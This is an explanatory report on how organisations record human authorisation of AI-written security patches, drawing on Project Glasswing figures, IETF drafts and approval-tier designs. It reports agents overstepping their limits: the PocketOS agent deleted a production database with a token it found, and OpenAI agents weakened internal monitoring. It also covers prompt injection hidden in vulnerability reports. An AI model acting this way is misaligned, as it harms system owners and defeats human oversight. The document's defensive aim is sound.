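# Recording Human Authorisation Between AI Vulnerability Findings and Fixes

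## How an AI finding becomes a change to a running system

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something its owners never meant to allow. An exploit is a working method of using that weakness, often a short program. A patch is a change to the code that removes the weakness. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits and patches. AI systems now find thousands of vulnerabilities and write patches for many of them, faster than people can check either. Someone must still decide whether a given patch may go into a given system.

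Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by the AI company Anthropic, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit for it. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have forged the certificate that proves a website's identity and hosted a fake bank site that looked genuine. The flaw now has a patch and a number, CVE-2026-5194, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a unique identifier. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, publishes its own notices, called Security Advisories, so a flaw may have both a CVE number and an advisory. Assessors also rate a flaw's severity as low, medium, high or critical, often based on a score from 0 to 10.

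Programmers rarely edit live software directly. They propose a change in a pull request, which shows exactly which lines would differ, and someone with permission either merges it into the main code or rejects it. Deployment, which installs the changed software on the machines that run it, is a separate step. Systems record events along the way in chronological logs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone who has the old hash can tell that the file has changed.

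### Who decides at each step

An AI finding starts out unconfirmed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "candidate" for any distinct crash or suspected weakness that its Claude models find, before triage. Triage means deciding whether a finding is real, how serious it is and what to do first. An agent, an AI system that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, can find candidates on its own.

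Organisations already differ in how they handle the next step, validation. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent, since renamed Codex Security, that tries to trigger the suspected flaw in an isolated test environment. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company uses one model to look for flaws and a different model to try to disprove the findings. Anthropic's standard process involves people earlier. According to the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), six outside security firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is a real bug, rate it and write the report.

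Severity determines which findings get fixed first, and Claude and human reviewers can rate it quite differently. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings that Anthropic compares. They agreed less often at the top, where the firms confirmed 170 of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical. Maintainers, who look after a project's code and decide what goes into it, are more sceptical still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The gap may not hold for findings that no maintainer has rated. Anthropic attributes it to projects applying their own severity rules, which Claude does not see.

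An agent can then write the fix and test it by checking that the changed code still compiles, that the original crash no longer happens and that nothing else has broken. None of this needs a person either, though a person may well look at the results.

People still approve changes almost everywhere, and the experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows why. Its maintainers signed up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends projects the model's reports with no human check. In November 2026 they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*: five real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports of nothing much, and one report whose requested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. An agent with the right to merge its own work could have added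 that vulnerability to curl. Stenberg calls the reports high in quality, though he thinks they use the word "vulnerability" far too readily, and notes that curl has raised its own bar for what counts as one. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through a long report and write the fix.

The last steps are deployment and a recheck. A patch in the project's own code protects nobody until the organisations that run the software install it, and Anthropic warns that the patches it counts may not be widely installed. A person or an agent should then check whether the weakness is gone. Agents already do some of this checking. Anthropic uses Claude to search for unreported patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them.

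The number of people involved depends on whose code it is. An outside finder such as Anthropic cannot change curl; it can only send a report or propose a patch. The maintainers, often volunteers, decide what to do, and their time is limited because finders by convention publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens within the 90 days. At least two organisations are therefore involved before a fix exists, and every user then decides when to install it.

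A company that fixes its own systems owns the code, the machines and usually the agent's account, so the only approval steps are the ones it sets up. Commercial products include such a step. In Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the model prepares a patch on a separate branch of the code, and Anthropic promises that "nothing ships without your approval". OpenAI attaches a patch to each finding for human review, then offers to apply it with one click. These steps are design choices, and a company can instead give an agent the credentials to merge and deploy. No person then acts between the candidate and the running system, except anyone who gave permission beforehand.

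Companies fixing their own code patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source maintainers responding to outside reports. By Anthropic's count, Claude Security's users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to enterprises fixing their own code. That speed is a reason to expect pressure on the approval step to build inside companies first.

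### What Project Glasswing has published

Project Glasswing provides counts for most stages of this path. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others. Anthropic gave these partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it was holding back from general release, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). At the same time, Anthropic scanned open-source projects itself, and the detailed figures cover that scanning.

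By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the six firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) recorded that the dashboard that week showed 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed across 281 projects and 97 patched. He added that "disclosed" here means reported to the maintainers, not made public.

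The figures 1,587 and 1,596 count different things, not two stages of one process. The 1,587 are findings that the model rated high or critical and reviewers confirmed, whether or not the maintainer had been told. The 1,596 are disclosed reports of every severity, and 1,129 reports went out unvetted at the maintainers' request. It seems that fewer than 500 of the disclosed findings had passed human review first.

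The newest dashboard, dated 2 November, uses all severities throughout.

| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Judged real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
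| Patched | 97 | 629 |

About 6% of reported findings thus had patches in May, and 12% did in November. Of all candidates, under 2% had patches in November. These figures are not failure rates, since many reports are recent and most candidates have never reached a maintainer, but they do show backlogs both before and after reporting. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identified the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed time to design patches.

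Anthropic responded to that bottleneck with OSS Scanner. *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as an optional fast track alongside the standard route, which keeps human review. Maintainers who choose the fast track get reports sooner but do the triage themselves, as curl's maintainers did.

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 7,349 entries on 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed, about 1,650 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the rest of the count as 4,866 reported but not marked fixed and 193 not yet reported.

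On the same day, Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched findings and its ledger listed 217 fixed ones. The gap is harder to explain because the two sources nearly agree on how many findings went to maintainers (5,087 on the dashboard and 5,083 in the ledger, if one adds Garrity's fixed and reported entries). One plausible reason is timing. Anthropic reveals a finding's project and details only once its disclosure window closes, so a finding may already have a patch while its ledger entry still reads "disclosed". The apparent pace of fixing also depends on the source. Garrity writes that the ledger gained just 15 fixes between early September and November, while the dashboard's figure rose from 421 to 629 over the same period.

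He also asks how the share of reviewed findings judged real could rise to 94.2% while duplicates piled up. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely ever to fix it. The rate therefore measures whether the bugs exist and is a weak guide to whether the reports were useful.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing partners between April and July. This figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and should not be added to the open-source counts.

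In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it odd that almost nothing had a patch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The company has a decent reason to withhold them, since a published description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. As a partial remedy, each ledger entry includes a hash of the finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes those details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This meets some of Schneier's objection, but slowly, and only for findings whose disclosure window has closed. In the meantime, outsiders can't check the totals.

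### Reviewers at Google and GitHub

Google's staff review each AI-written patch before it goes to a maintainer, though Google describes this review as temporary. CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, traces a flaw to its cause and writes a fix. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes in six months, and that human researchers "currently" reviewed every patch before submission. In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its long-running free service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to find crashes. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes the sequence. After OSS-Fuzz finds a crash, CodeMender diagnoses it and writes a patch, and automated tests check in isolation that the code compiles, the crash is gone and nothing else has broken. Google sends nothing to projects that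 refuse AI-written code, and any project can opt out. Google engineers also read each proposed patch, which the post calls "a temporary measure during this beta phase".

When that phase ends, the maintainer may be the first person to read the patch. That could be fine, because the tests are strict and a crash that a machine can reproduce is much stronger evidence than a model's opinion about some code. But the process would then include one human decision instead of two, and an overworked volunteer would make it.

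GitHub Security Lab, a research team at GitHub, also uses agents to look for flaws and checks their findings itself before reporting them to maintainers. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, lab researcher Peter Stöckli explains that a person validates every report and judges whether it is worth a maintainer's time. The team generally drops lower-severity findings, includes a working demonstration of the problem and usually sends the report from a staff member's own account, so that the maintainer has someone to ask. Stöckli credits these practices for a fix rate of 95%. This figure is not comparable with Glasswing's 12%, because the lab filters its findings heavily before reporting them. He does not say whether the human review is meant to be permanent.

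A maintainer who gets a report from GitHub's team can see from the named account which person is responsible for it. Much less is public about who handled the 629 patched findings on Anthropic's dashboard. The details under each hash include the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, but not the name of the reviewer who judged the finding real or the maintainer who accepted the fix. The merged pull request will usually carry an account name, which shows only that some person or agent used that account. When a company patches its own systems, an outsider may see nothing. If something breaks a month after a patch goes in, a regulator, an insurer or a customer may want to know who allowed the change. What would show that a person authorised it?

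## What it means to authorise a fix and to answer for it

Suppose an agent finds a flaw in a bank's login service and writes a patch. A security analyst reads the report and agrees the flaw is real. An engineer who knows the code reads the patch and thinks it is good. But permission to change the live service on a Friday afternoon has to come from whoever runs it, and that person may prefer to leave the flaw in place until Monday. All three might say they "signed off", and an outsider who finds only the word "approved" in a log cannot tell which of them agreed to what.

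### Review, approval, authorisation and risk acceptance

| Decision | Question it settles | Who can make it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a finding | Is the weakness real, and how serious is it? | Someone able to judge the evidence | Whether a particular fix is any good |
| Approving a patch | Does this code remove the weakness without breaking anything else? | Someone who knows the code, such as a maintainer | Whether and when to install it on a given system |
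| Authorising a deployment | May this change go into this system now? | Someone with authority over the system | Whether the change will work |
| Accepting a risk | May the weakness stay, and until when? | Someone with authority over the losses it could cause | Whether an attacker will use it |

Reviewing and approving are judgements about facts and require expertise, whereas authorising a deployment and accepting a risk are uses of power and require a position in the organisation. An outside cryptographer, however skilled, can only review the bank's software. Someone with authority at the bank, such as the head of payments, can authorise a change to it even if they can't read the code.

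Taking a vulnerability report seriously, merging a patch and installing the new version are separate decisions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next. The maintainers of curl can take a report seriously and still refuse the change it asks for. When they merge a patch, they have no say in whether a hospital installs the new version.

In a small company, one person may make all four decisions in five minutes. They are still worth keeping separate, because when a fix goes wrong, somebody will need to work out whether the diagnosis, the code or the timing was at fault.

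Authorisation in this strict sense is permission for a defined action, given beforehand by someone with the authority to give it. Much workplace permission doesn't meet this definition. "Sort out the security backlog" defines no action, and approval the morning after a fix comes too late. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. An instruction to do a job therefore needs explicit limits, since an agent may take it to cover whatever seems to help.

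### Borrowed authority

An agent has no authority of its own to change a company's systems, so it acts on authority that a person has given it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how this authority should pass from the person to the organisation that runs the agent, then to the main agent, then to any helper agents it starts, and finally to the tool that does the work. The authority may shrink at each step but should never grow. If an engineer may change only the test version of a service, an agent working for her and its helpers may do no more than that. Surapani and colleagues also want the person to be able to see what the agent did with the authority, step in while it is working and contest the result afterwards.

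Authorisation is separate from authentication, which establishes who is making a request. A program usually authenticates itself with a token, a long secret string that works much like a password. A valid token shows that the request comes from a known account, but not that anyone wanted that particular request.

In April 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, an American company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. The deletion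 took nine seconds and involved no request for confirmation.

The agent had found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom web domains. Crane says he had no idea it could also delete production data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token covered the entire account, the broadest level Railway offers. Narrower levels existed, though Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's system checked the token, found it valid and carried out the deletion, just as it would have for an engineer's script.

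So the token permitted the deletion, but nobody had authorised it. At most, Crane had authorised changes to web domains. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the model could fail to follow those rules, and the token set the only limit that Railway's system enforced. Crane and Railway both have reputations to protect, but their accounts agree on the facts that matter here, the token and the deletion. The agent's "confession", which both news reports quote at length, is much weaker evidence because the model wrote it after the event, when Crane asked for an explanation.

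Railway recovered the data. It also changed its systems so that every deletion now waits 48 hours before taking effect, as deletions from its dashboard already did. The delay gives a person time to undo a deletion that nobody authorised, though it doesn't authorise anything itself. For many companies, that time may be more useful than another approval box.

Another problem is that strangers write many of the vulnerability reports agents read. Someone could hide an instruction in a report telling the agent to remove a security check as part of the fix. Security engineers call an intermediary in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Surapani and colleagues classify such hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, as a way around authorisation, since the agent acts on a stranger's text with the authority of the person it works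 for. A better model may follow such instructions less often, and a token with narrow permissions limits the damage when it does follow them.

Companies have long guarded against misused authority by splitting it. In a well-run accounts department, one person approves a payment and another makes it, so stealing money takes two people. The same separation of duties would stop an agent from approving a patch it wrote, or from deploying one without somebody else's permission. The separation fails unnoticed if the agent works through an engineer's own account, because the log then records the engineer as proposing, approving and merging the change. A second AI model can help check the work, as at Cloudflare, but both models' authority comes from the same company, and one model's agreement with the other does not authorise any action.

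### Why a click is not a grant

In many agent products, the agent pauses before doing something drastic and continues once the user clicks "yes" in a dialog box. The agent's own software usually displays the box, words the question and logs the answer, so if that software is faulty, the record of consent is unreliable too.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a sturdier approach. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how existing standards for logins and permissions could apply to agents. An IETF working group adopted the proposal and in September replaced it with the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), which is still a draft and creates no legal duty.

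According to the July text from the IETF (2026), clicks in an agent's own window "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The September version keeps those words. An agent must connect the click to a grant, which is an authorisation that a system outside the agent's control issues and logs. The grant states what it covers and when it expires.

The draft builds on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act for a user without knowing the user's password. To deploy a patch, an agent sends a request to an authorisation server, a separate system that holds the rules. If the rules require a person's approval, the server can refuse the request or ask someone to approve it, for example through a phone notification. Once that person has signed in, read the request and approved it, the server issues a token, which the agent presents to the deployment system. That system checks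 the token before changing anything.

A token from such a server doesn't always show that a human approved the action, because the draft also allows an agent to obtain one on its own behalf. The protocol behind the phone notification is also poorly suited to approvals that come up in the middle of a task, as they often will when an agent is working on a fix. The IETF draft notes that this may need more design work. Another draft, *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), proposes its own framework for delegating specific operations to agents in a form that others can verify.

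### Approving the exact action

A grant can still be too vague to be useful. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that where a policy requires a person to approve each action, the approval must cover the action's exact arguments, meaning the details that determine its effect. In their invented example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its written policy is narrower and easier to check. Each external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before the email was sent.

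One email in the example passes. The authorisation server's log shows that a user named Alvarez approved a grant for that recipient and file at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the mail gateway delivered the same file to the same address. Another email, to a press address, fails. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's name, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no matching grant. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this email broke the policy. They leave open whether Alvarez wanted to send it, and whether a bare confirmation should ever count inside an organisation or in law.

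For a patch, the relevant details would include the hash of its code, the system it will go into and the period in which the agent may install it. A grant that reads only "deploy security fix" would cover a good patch, a bad one and a patch for some other service.

Zhao and colleagues support the argument with a short proof that compares two possible histories of the same deployment. In the first, a person approved the exact patch. In the second, nobody did, but the agent's log contains the same confirmation. Unless an independent record shows the approval with its details, an auditor sees identical records in both cases. A rule that classifies the patch as authorised from those records will be wrong in the second history, so a rule that must never produce false claims can't classify it as authorised in either.

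The proof assumes, among other things, that the independent system records events accurately and that the person using an account is its owner. The second assumption fails if someone steals an engineer's login. If the assumptions hold, the argument is convincing, and it is directly relevant to software that lets users apply a fix with one click. That click could well be authorisation, provided a separate system recorded which code it covered.

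The IETF draft already describes part of the necessary mechanism, called transaction tokens. Each token works for a single transaction and becomes useless if anyone changes the transaction's details, such as the amount of a payment. In the draft, this restriction is meant to limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. If the token contained a patch's hash, the same restriction would stop an agent from using permission for one patch to install another.

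### Standing authorisation and approval tiers

People cannot carefully approve thousands of fixes one at a time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that asking for approval of every action may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The usual solution is standing authorisation, where somebody gives permission once for all actions of a certain class that meet stated conditions. For example, a company might let an agent install minor library updates on its test servers whenever the automated tests pass.

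Nobody then looks at each update. A person's judgement goes into the conditions instead, so a separate system must be able to check whether they are met. A condition such as "low-risk changes" isn't enough if the agent decides which changes are low-risk.

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose three tiers of approval for security teams at financial firms:

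- Tier 1 covers reversible work such as looking up information, summarising and triage. The agent needs no approval.
- Tier 2 covers medium-impact actions, reversible steps to contain an attack and draft notices to regulators. An analyst must countersign.
- Tier 3 covers severe cases and actions that are hard to reverse, affect customers or bind the firm towards a regulator. A named person must approve explicitly and record a reason.

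In the paper's example, an agent examines an email that seems to impersonate a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the case medium severity with 0.71 confidence, and recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, so the case goes to tier 2 and work stops until an analyst countersigns. By the same logic, a temporary block on suspicious traffic would probably fall into tier 2, and a patch to a live payment system would probably fall into tier 3 if it could disrupt customers.

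Fatouros and colleagues have not tested this design in production, and they had not run their evaluation plan when they published it in May. Letting the main agent choose the tier looks risky. The agent bases its choice on the type of action, its severity, the agent's confidence and whether anyone can reverse the action. If it wrongly classifies a deletion as reversible, it could choose a tier that bypasses the people who would have stopped the deletion.

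The design logs the agent's reasons, which helps investigators later. The evaluation plan would also compare the agent's choices with labelled examples, with a pass mark of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent could pass and still make mistakes, and the score doesn't count a missed tier 3 action as worse than an unnecessary request for approval. It would be safer for a system outside the agent's control to set a minimum tier for each type of action. Errors in severity may matter less, at least with Claude, because outside reviewers often lowered its "critical" ratings. Overrating severity sends more work to people, which is slow but fairly safe.

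Tiers also work only if the agent cannot bypass them. Deleting a production database would surely belong in tier 3, but PocketOS's agent sent its request straight to Railway with a token it had found. Fatouros and colleagues try to prevent this by sending every tool call through a layer that checks it against a list of allowed tools and refuses any call that arrives without such a list. An agent that finds a token in a forgotten file could still get around this layer if it can reach the outside service some other way.

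### Hard cases

An engineer who approves 40 patches with one click has authorised them if the grant identifies each patch by its hash and names the system it will go into. Zhao and colleagues' email policy similarly allows one grant to list several documents for the same recipient. A click on "all critical fixes this week" is a standing authorisation, because the agent may not have written some of the fixes yet, and it needs conditions that a system can check. A grant that lists 40 patches is not evidence that anyone can properly judge that many in one sitting.

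In an emergency, approval may come after the fix. If attackers are already using a flaw, an engineer might tell an agent to install a fix at three in the morning, and the manager with authority over the system might approve it at nine. The manager's approval settles whether the fix may stay, but it cannot authorise something that has already happened. Companies can prepare by giving emergency authority in advance, stating who may take which actions in what circumstances and how soon somebody must review them. Without such a rule, an accurate record would describe the fix as an unauthorised change that a manager later endorsed, though installing it may have been right.

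An agent may also edit a patch after a person has approved it. Any edit, even a corrected spelling in a comment, changes the hash, so the approval no longer covers the code. The rule is crude, which lets a deployment system apply it without judging which edits are harmless.

If colleagues merge other work after the approval, the same ten-line patch may behave differently in the changed code, even though its own hash still matches. Recording a hash of the complete code would reveal the change, but every merge would then require a new approval. A busy team could instead give standing authorisation for cases where the patch hasn't changed and all the tests pass again.

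An engineer may merge a patch she cannot assess, such as a change to cryptographic code when her work is building web pages. If she has authority over the system, her authorisation is valid, but it doesn't count as approval of the code. She should get that approval from someone else or say openly that she is relying on automated tests. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what a person understood. A reader of the log will still tend to assume that she understood the patch.

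Many companies have software that automatically restores the previous version of a service if errors appear after a deployment. Nobody approves the rollback when it happens, so it relies on standing authorisation. That is sensible for an ordinary update, but rolling back a security fix restores the vulnerability, possibly after attackers have learned from the patch where to look. Whoever authorises the deployment should therefore decide in advance how long the old version may run, and the rollback should alert someone who can accept that risk or block access to the service.

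Last, somebody may decide not to fix a flaw. This is often reasonable, because the fix may be riskier than the flaw or the company may be about to retire the system. The decision counts as risk acceptance when a named person with authority over the possible losses makes it and sets a date to review it. A security analyst can recommend accepting the risk but usually can't make the decision, because the losses would fall on another part of the business.

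Accepting a risk requires a decision to tolerate it, so a finding that sits unread in a queue is not an accepted risk. A maintainer who rejects a finding as too minor to count as a vulnerability is making a triage decision, not accepting the risk. Most of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard have no patch yet, but the count does not show how many of those risks anyone has accepted. A maintainer can accept a risk only for the project, because each company that runs the software has its own losses to consider.

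### Who answers for the result

Responsibility can mean carrying out an action, being accountable for it, or being legally liable for it. A person or an agent may carry out the action. The person accountable must explain what happened and why they allowed it. Someone may also be legally liable, in which case a court or regulator can make them pay. At PocketOS, the agent did the deleting, Crane had to answer to customers, and Railway published an explanation of its own part. Their explanations don't settle who is liable, because that depends on contracts and on laws that differ between countries.

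Putting a named person on each approval can make the wrong person accountable. After studying several well-known accidents and their press coverage, Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people may wrongly hold a human operator responsible for a system over which that person had limited control. John Naughton's column in The Observer lists some of those operators: the staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber car. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. This may happen by accident, according to a description of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

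An approver of AI-written patches could easily end up in that position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent that proposed freezing customers' accounts and a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that is about a minute and a half each. The book argues that the lender still answers for the frozen accounts and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. The error arose before the review, in the agent's grounds for its proposal, and the book argues that the lender should correct it there. This is the book's own argument, and it notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its work.

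The better response to Elish's warning is to keep the approver's name in the log and give that person the authority, time and information to make a real decision. Sometimes the named person really is to blame, and if every approver could plead overwork or ignorance, recording names would achieve nothing and a careless engineer would have a ready excuse. Approvers need to be able to refuse or delay a patch without being penalised, and their workload must leave them time to read. The information they receive should include the finding, the exact change, the test results and what will happen if the patch fails.

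*Don't blame me* (2026) examines how overseers see their own role, using a simulated decision that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one. These feelings don't establish whether participants were responsible, but the study connects them to a standard view in ethics that people are responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood the situation well enough. An engineer who can't refuse a patch contributes little to the outcome, and one who can't assess it lacks the necessary understanding.

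GitHub Security Lab's arrangement is closer to fair, because the staff member named on a report belongs to a team that has checked the finding and could have chosen not to report it. A company that gives an engineer 300 patches a day and a single "approve" button has also made a decision, and the manager who set that workload should have to answer for it.

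## What the oversight record must contain

An oversight record is a set of linked entries that show which person authorised which action on which finding, on what evidence and with what result. It needs linked entries rather than a single form because the facts arise at different times and in different places. For example, a scanner might produce evidence in the morning, an engineer might decide what to do at lunchtime, and the deployment system might log what it installed that afternoon.

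Many fields might be useful one day, so each one needs a reason to be in the record. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a test for records of decisions in general. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. A field belongs in the record if removing it would stop the reader from doing at least one of these things. Brandes developed the test for matters such as clearing an image for an advertising campaign, but it also suits patches well. The reader of a patch record may be an engineer investigating an outage, an auditor, an insurer, or the approver trying to show that she had good reasons. Brandes doesn't claim that passing the test satisfies any law.

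### The finding

The record starts with the finding and its evidence: which code or setting is weak, what an attacker could do with it, and how to reproduce the problem. Without the evidence, a reader can see that the company changed something but can't tell whether anything was wrong.

The next field identifies the model that reported the finding, its version and the tools it used, and gives the same details for the model that wrote the patch. If a company later learns that one version of a model tends to leave out a particular error check, it can search for the patches that version wrote, rather than review every patch recorded only as "AI-generated".

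The record should name whoever validated the finding and state the method used, since reading a report is a much weaker check than reproducing the flaw. If another model validated it, the record should identify that model. If nobody did, as with the unvetted reports that some maintainers accept from Anthropic, the field should read "none", because a blank could also mean that somebody checked and forgot to write it down.

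The record must show whether the AI scanner or the human reviewer assigned each severity rating, because a single final figure hides any disagreement between them. It is just as important to record the business context, including what the system does, who depends on it, and how much money or personal data passes through it. A medium-severity flaw in payroll software may well deserve attention before a critical one on a demonstration server. Without this context, a reader can't judge whether delaying a fix was reasonable.

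### The proposed change

There is usually more than one way to deal with a flaw, so the record should include one line on each serious option, such as patching the code, changing a setting, temporarily blocking some traffic, switching the feature off or doing nothing. A reader can then ask why the engineer didn't switch the feature off overnight, and can see when the agent offered her only one choice.

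To identify the change, the record needs a hash of the patch and a list of the target systems, because an approval has to cover the exact action. "Production" is too vague for a target, as it might mean three servers or three hundred.

Test results should include the failures, the version of the code that each test ran on, and who wrote the tests, because an agent that misunderstands a flaw may write a bad patch and then a test that the patch passes. Known side effects need their own line, since fixes often break things that relied on the old behaviour. That line shows whether the approver knew that a fix would stop a nightly job and accepted the trade-off, or was never told, in which case the fault probably lies with whoever prepared the request.

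### The approval

The approver's entry needs to show her individual user account, since anyone on the team could have used a shared login such as "ops-admin". It should also give her role when she gave approval and the rule or delegation that gave her authority over the system. If she has changed jobs a year later, the staff directory may list only her new post.

The record of what the approver saw is probably the easiest field to forget, and it could be the most important in a dispute. She may have had the full patch, the test results and a warning about the nightly job, or just a two-line summary by the agent that wrote the patch. A stored copy of the page would show which. The minimum record in *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, also separates evidence that influenced a decision from evidence that was merely available. Only the approver can supply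 that distinction, but an investigator could learn where to look first from one sentence about which test she relied on.

Her decision may be yes, no, not yet, or yes on certain conditions. The record should include refusals, because without them nobody can tell a careful approver from one who accepts everything. *VITAL* also calls for recording any substantive dissent and the controls on which a decision depends. For instance, an approval that assumes a low limit on refunds should lapse if somebody raises the limit. Every approval also needs a scope and an expiry time, or an agent could use it months later, when the code around the patch has changed. Brandes observes that people read status words too broadly and take "released", for example, to mean cleared for any use. "Approved" is easy to misread in the same way, so it helps to write down what the approval doesn't cover.

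The approver should add a sentence or two on her reasons when she makes the decision. Brandes draws this rule from administrative law. In 2020 the US Supreme Court restated that courts review a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. A reader can't tell an honest explanation written after an outage from an excuse. Corrections should therefore be new entries that point to the old ones, as in the design by Fatouros and colleagues.

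A required field can be present but contain nothing useful. When Brandes ran an automatic format check on deliberately damaged sample records, it caught every missing required field but accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were empty. Brandes also looked at 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the case fell under the rule. This figure is rough because the sample is small and a language model did the grading, which Brandes checked. An oversight record containing only "approved, security fix" would be just as uninformative, and it would also pass a format check.

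### The result

The deployment system should log the hash of the code it installed, which machines received it and when, so that a reader can compare what happened with what the engineer allowed. A successful installation shows only that the new code arrived, so the recheck repeats the original demonstration of the flaw and checks that the service still works.

The rollback field identifies the previous version, who or what may restore it, and how long that version may run. A rollback needs its own entry and reopens the finding.

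If the weakness remains, the record needs a risk acceptance with an owner, a reason, any temporary protection and an end date. Without both an owner and an end date, nobody has to review the flaw again.

### A worked example

A hypothetical online shop runs its refund service on three groups of servers, called clusters A, B and C. An AI scanner reports that the service checks whether a customer has logged in but not whether the order belongs to that customer, so anyone with an account could send other people's refunds to a card of their choice. An agent writes a patch to add the missing check. Ruth Adler, the engineer who runs the service, has to decide whether to approve it.

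| Time | Entry | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:12 | Finding | Scanner | Missing permission check; a test request that exploits it; model, version and tools; rated critical |
| 09:50 | Validation | Ticket system | Analyst Paul Denham reproduces the flaw on a test copy; rates it high, because the service limits each refund to £200 |
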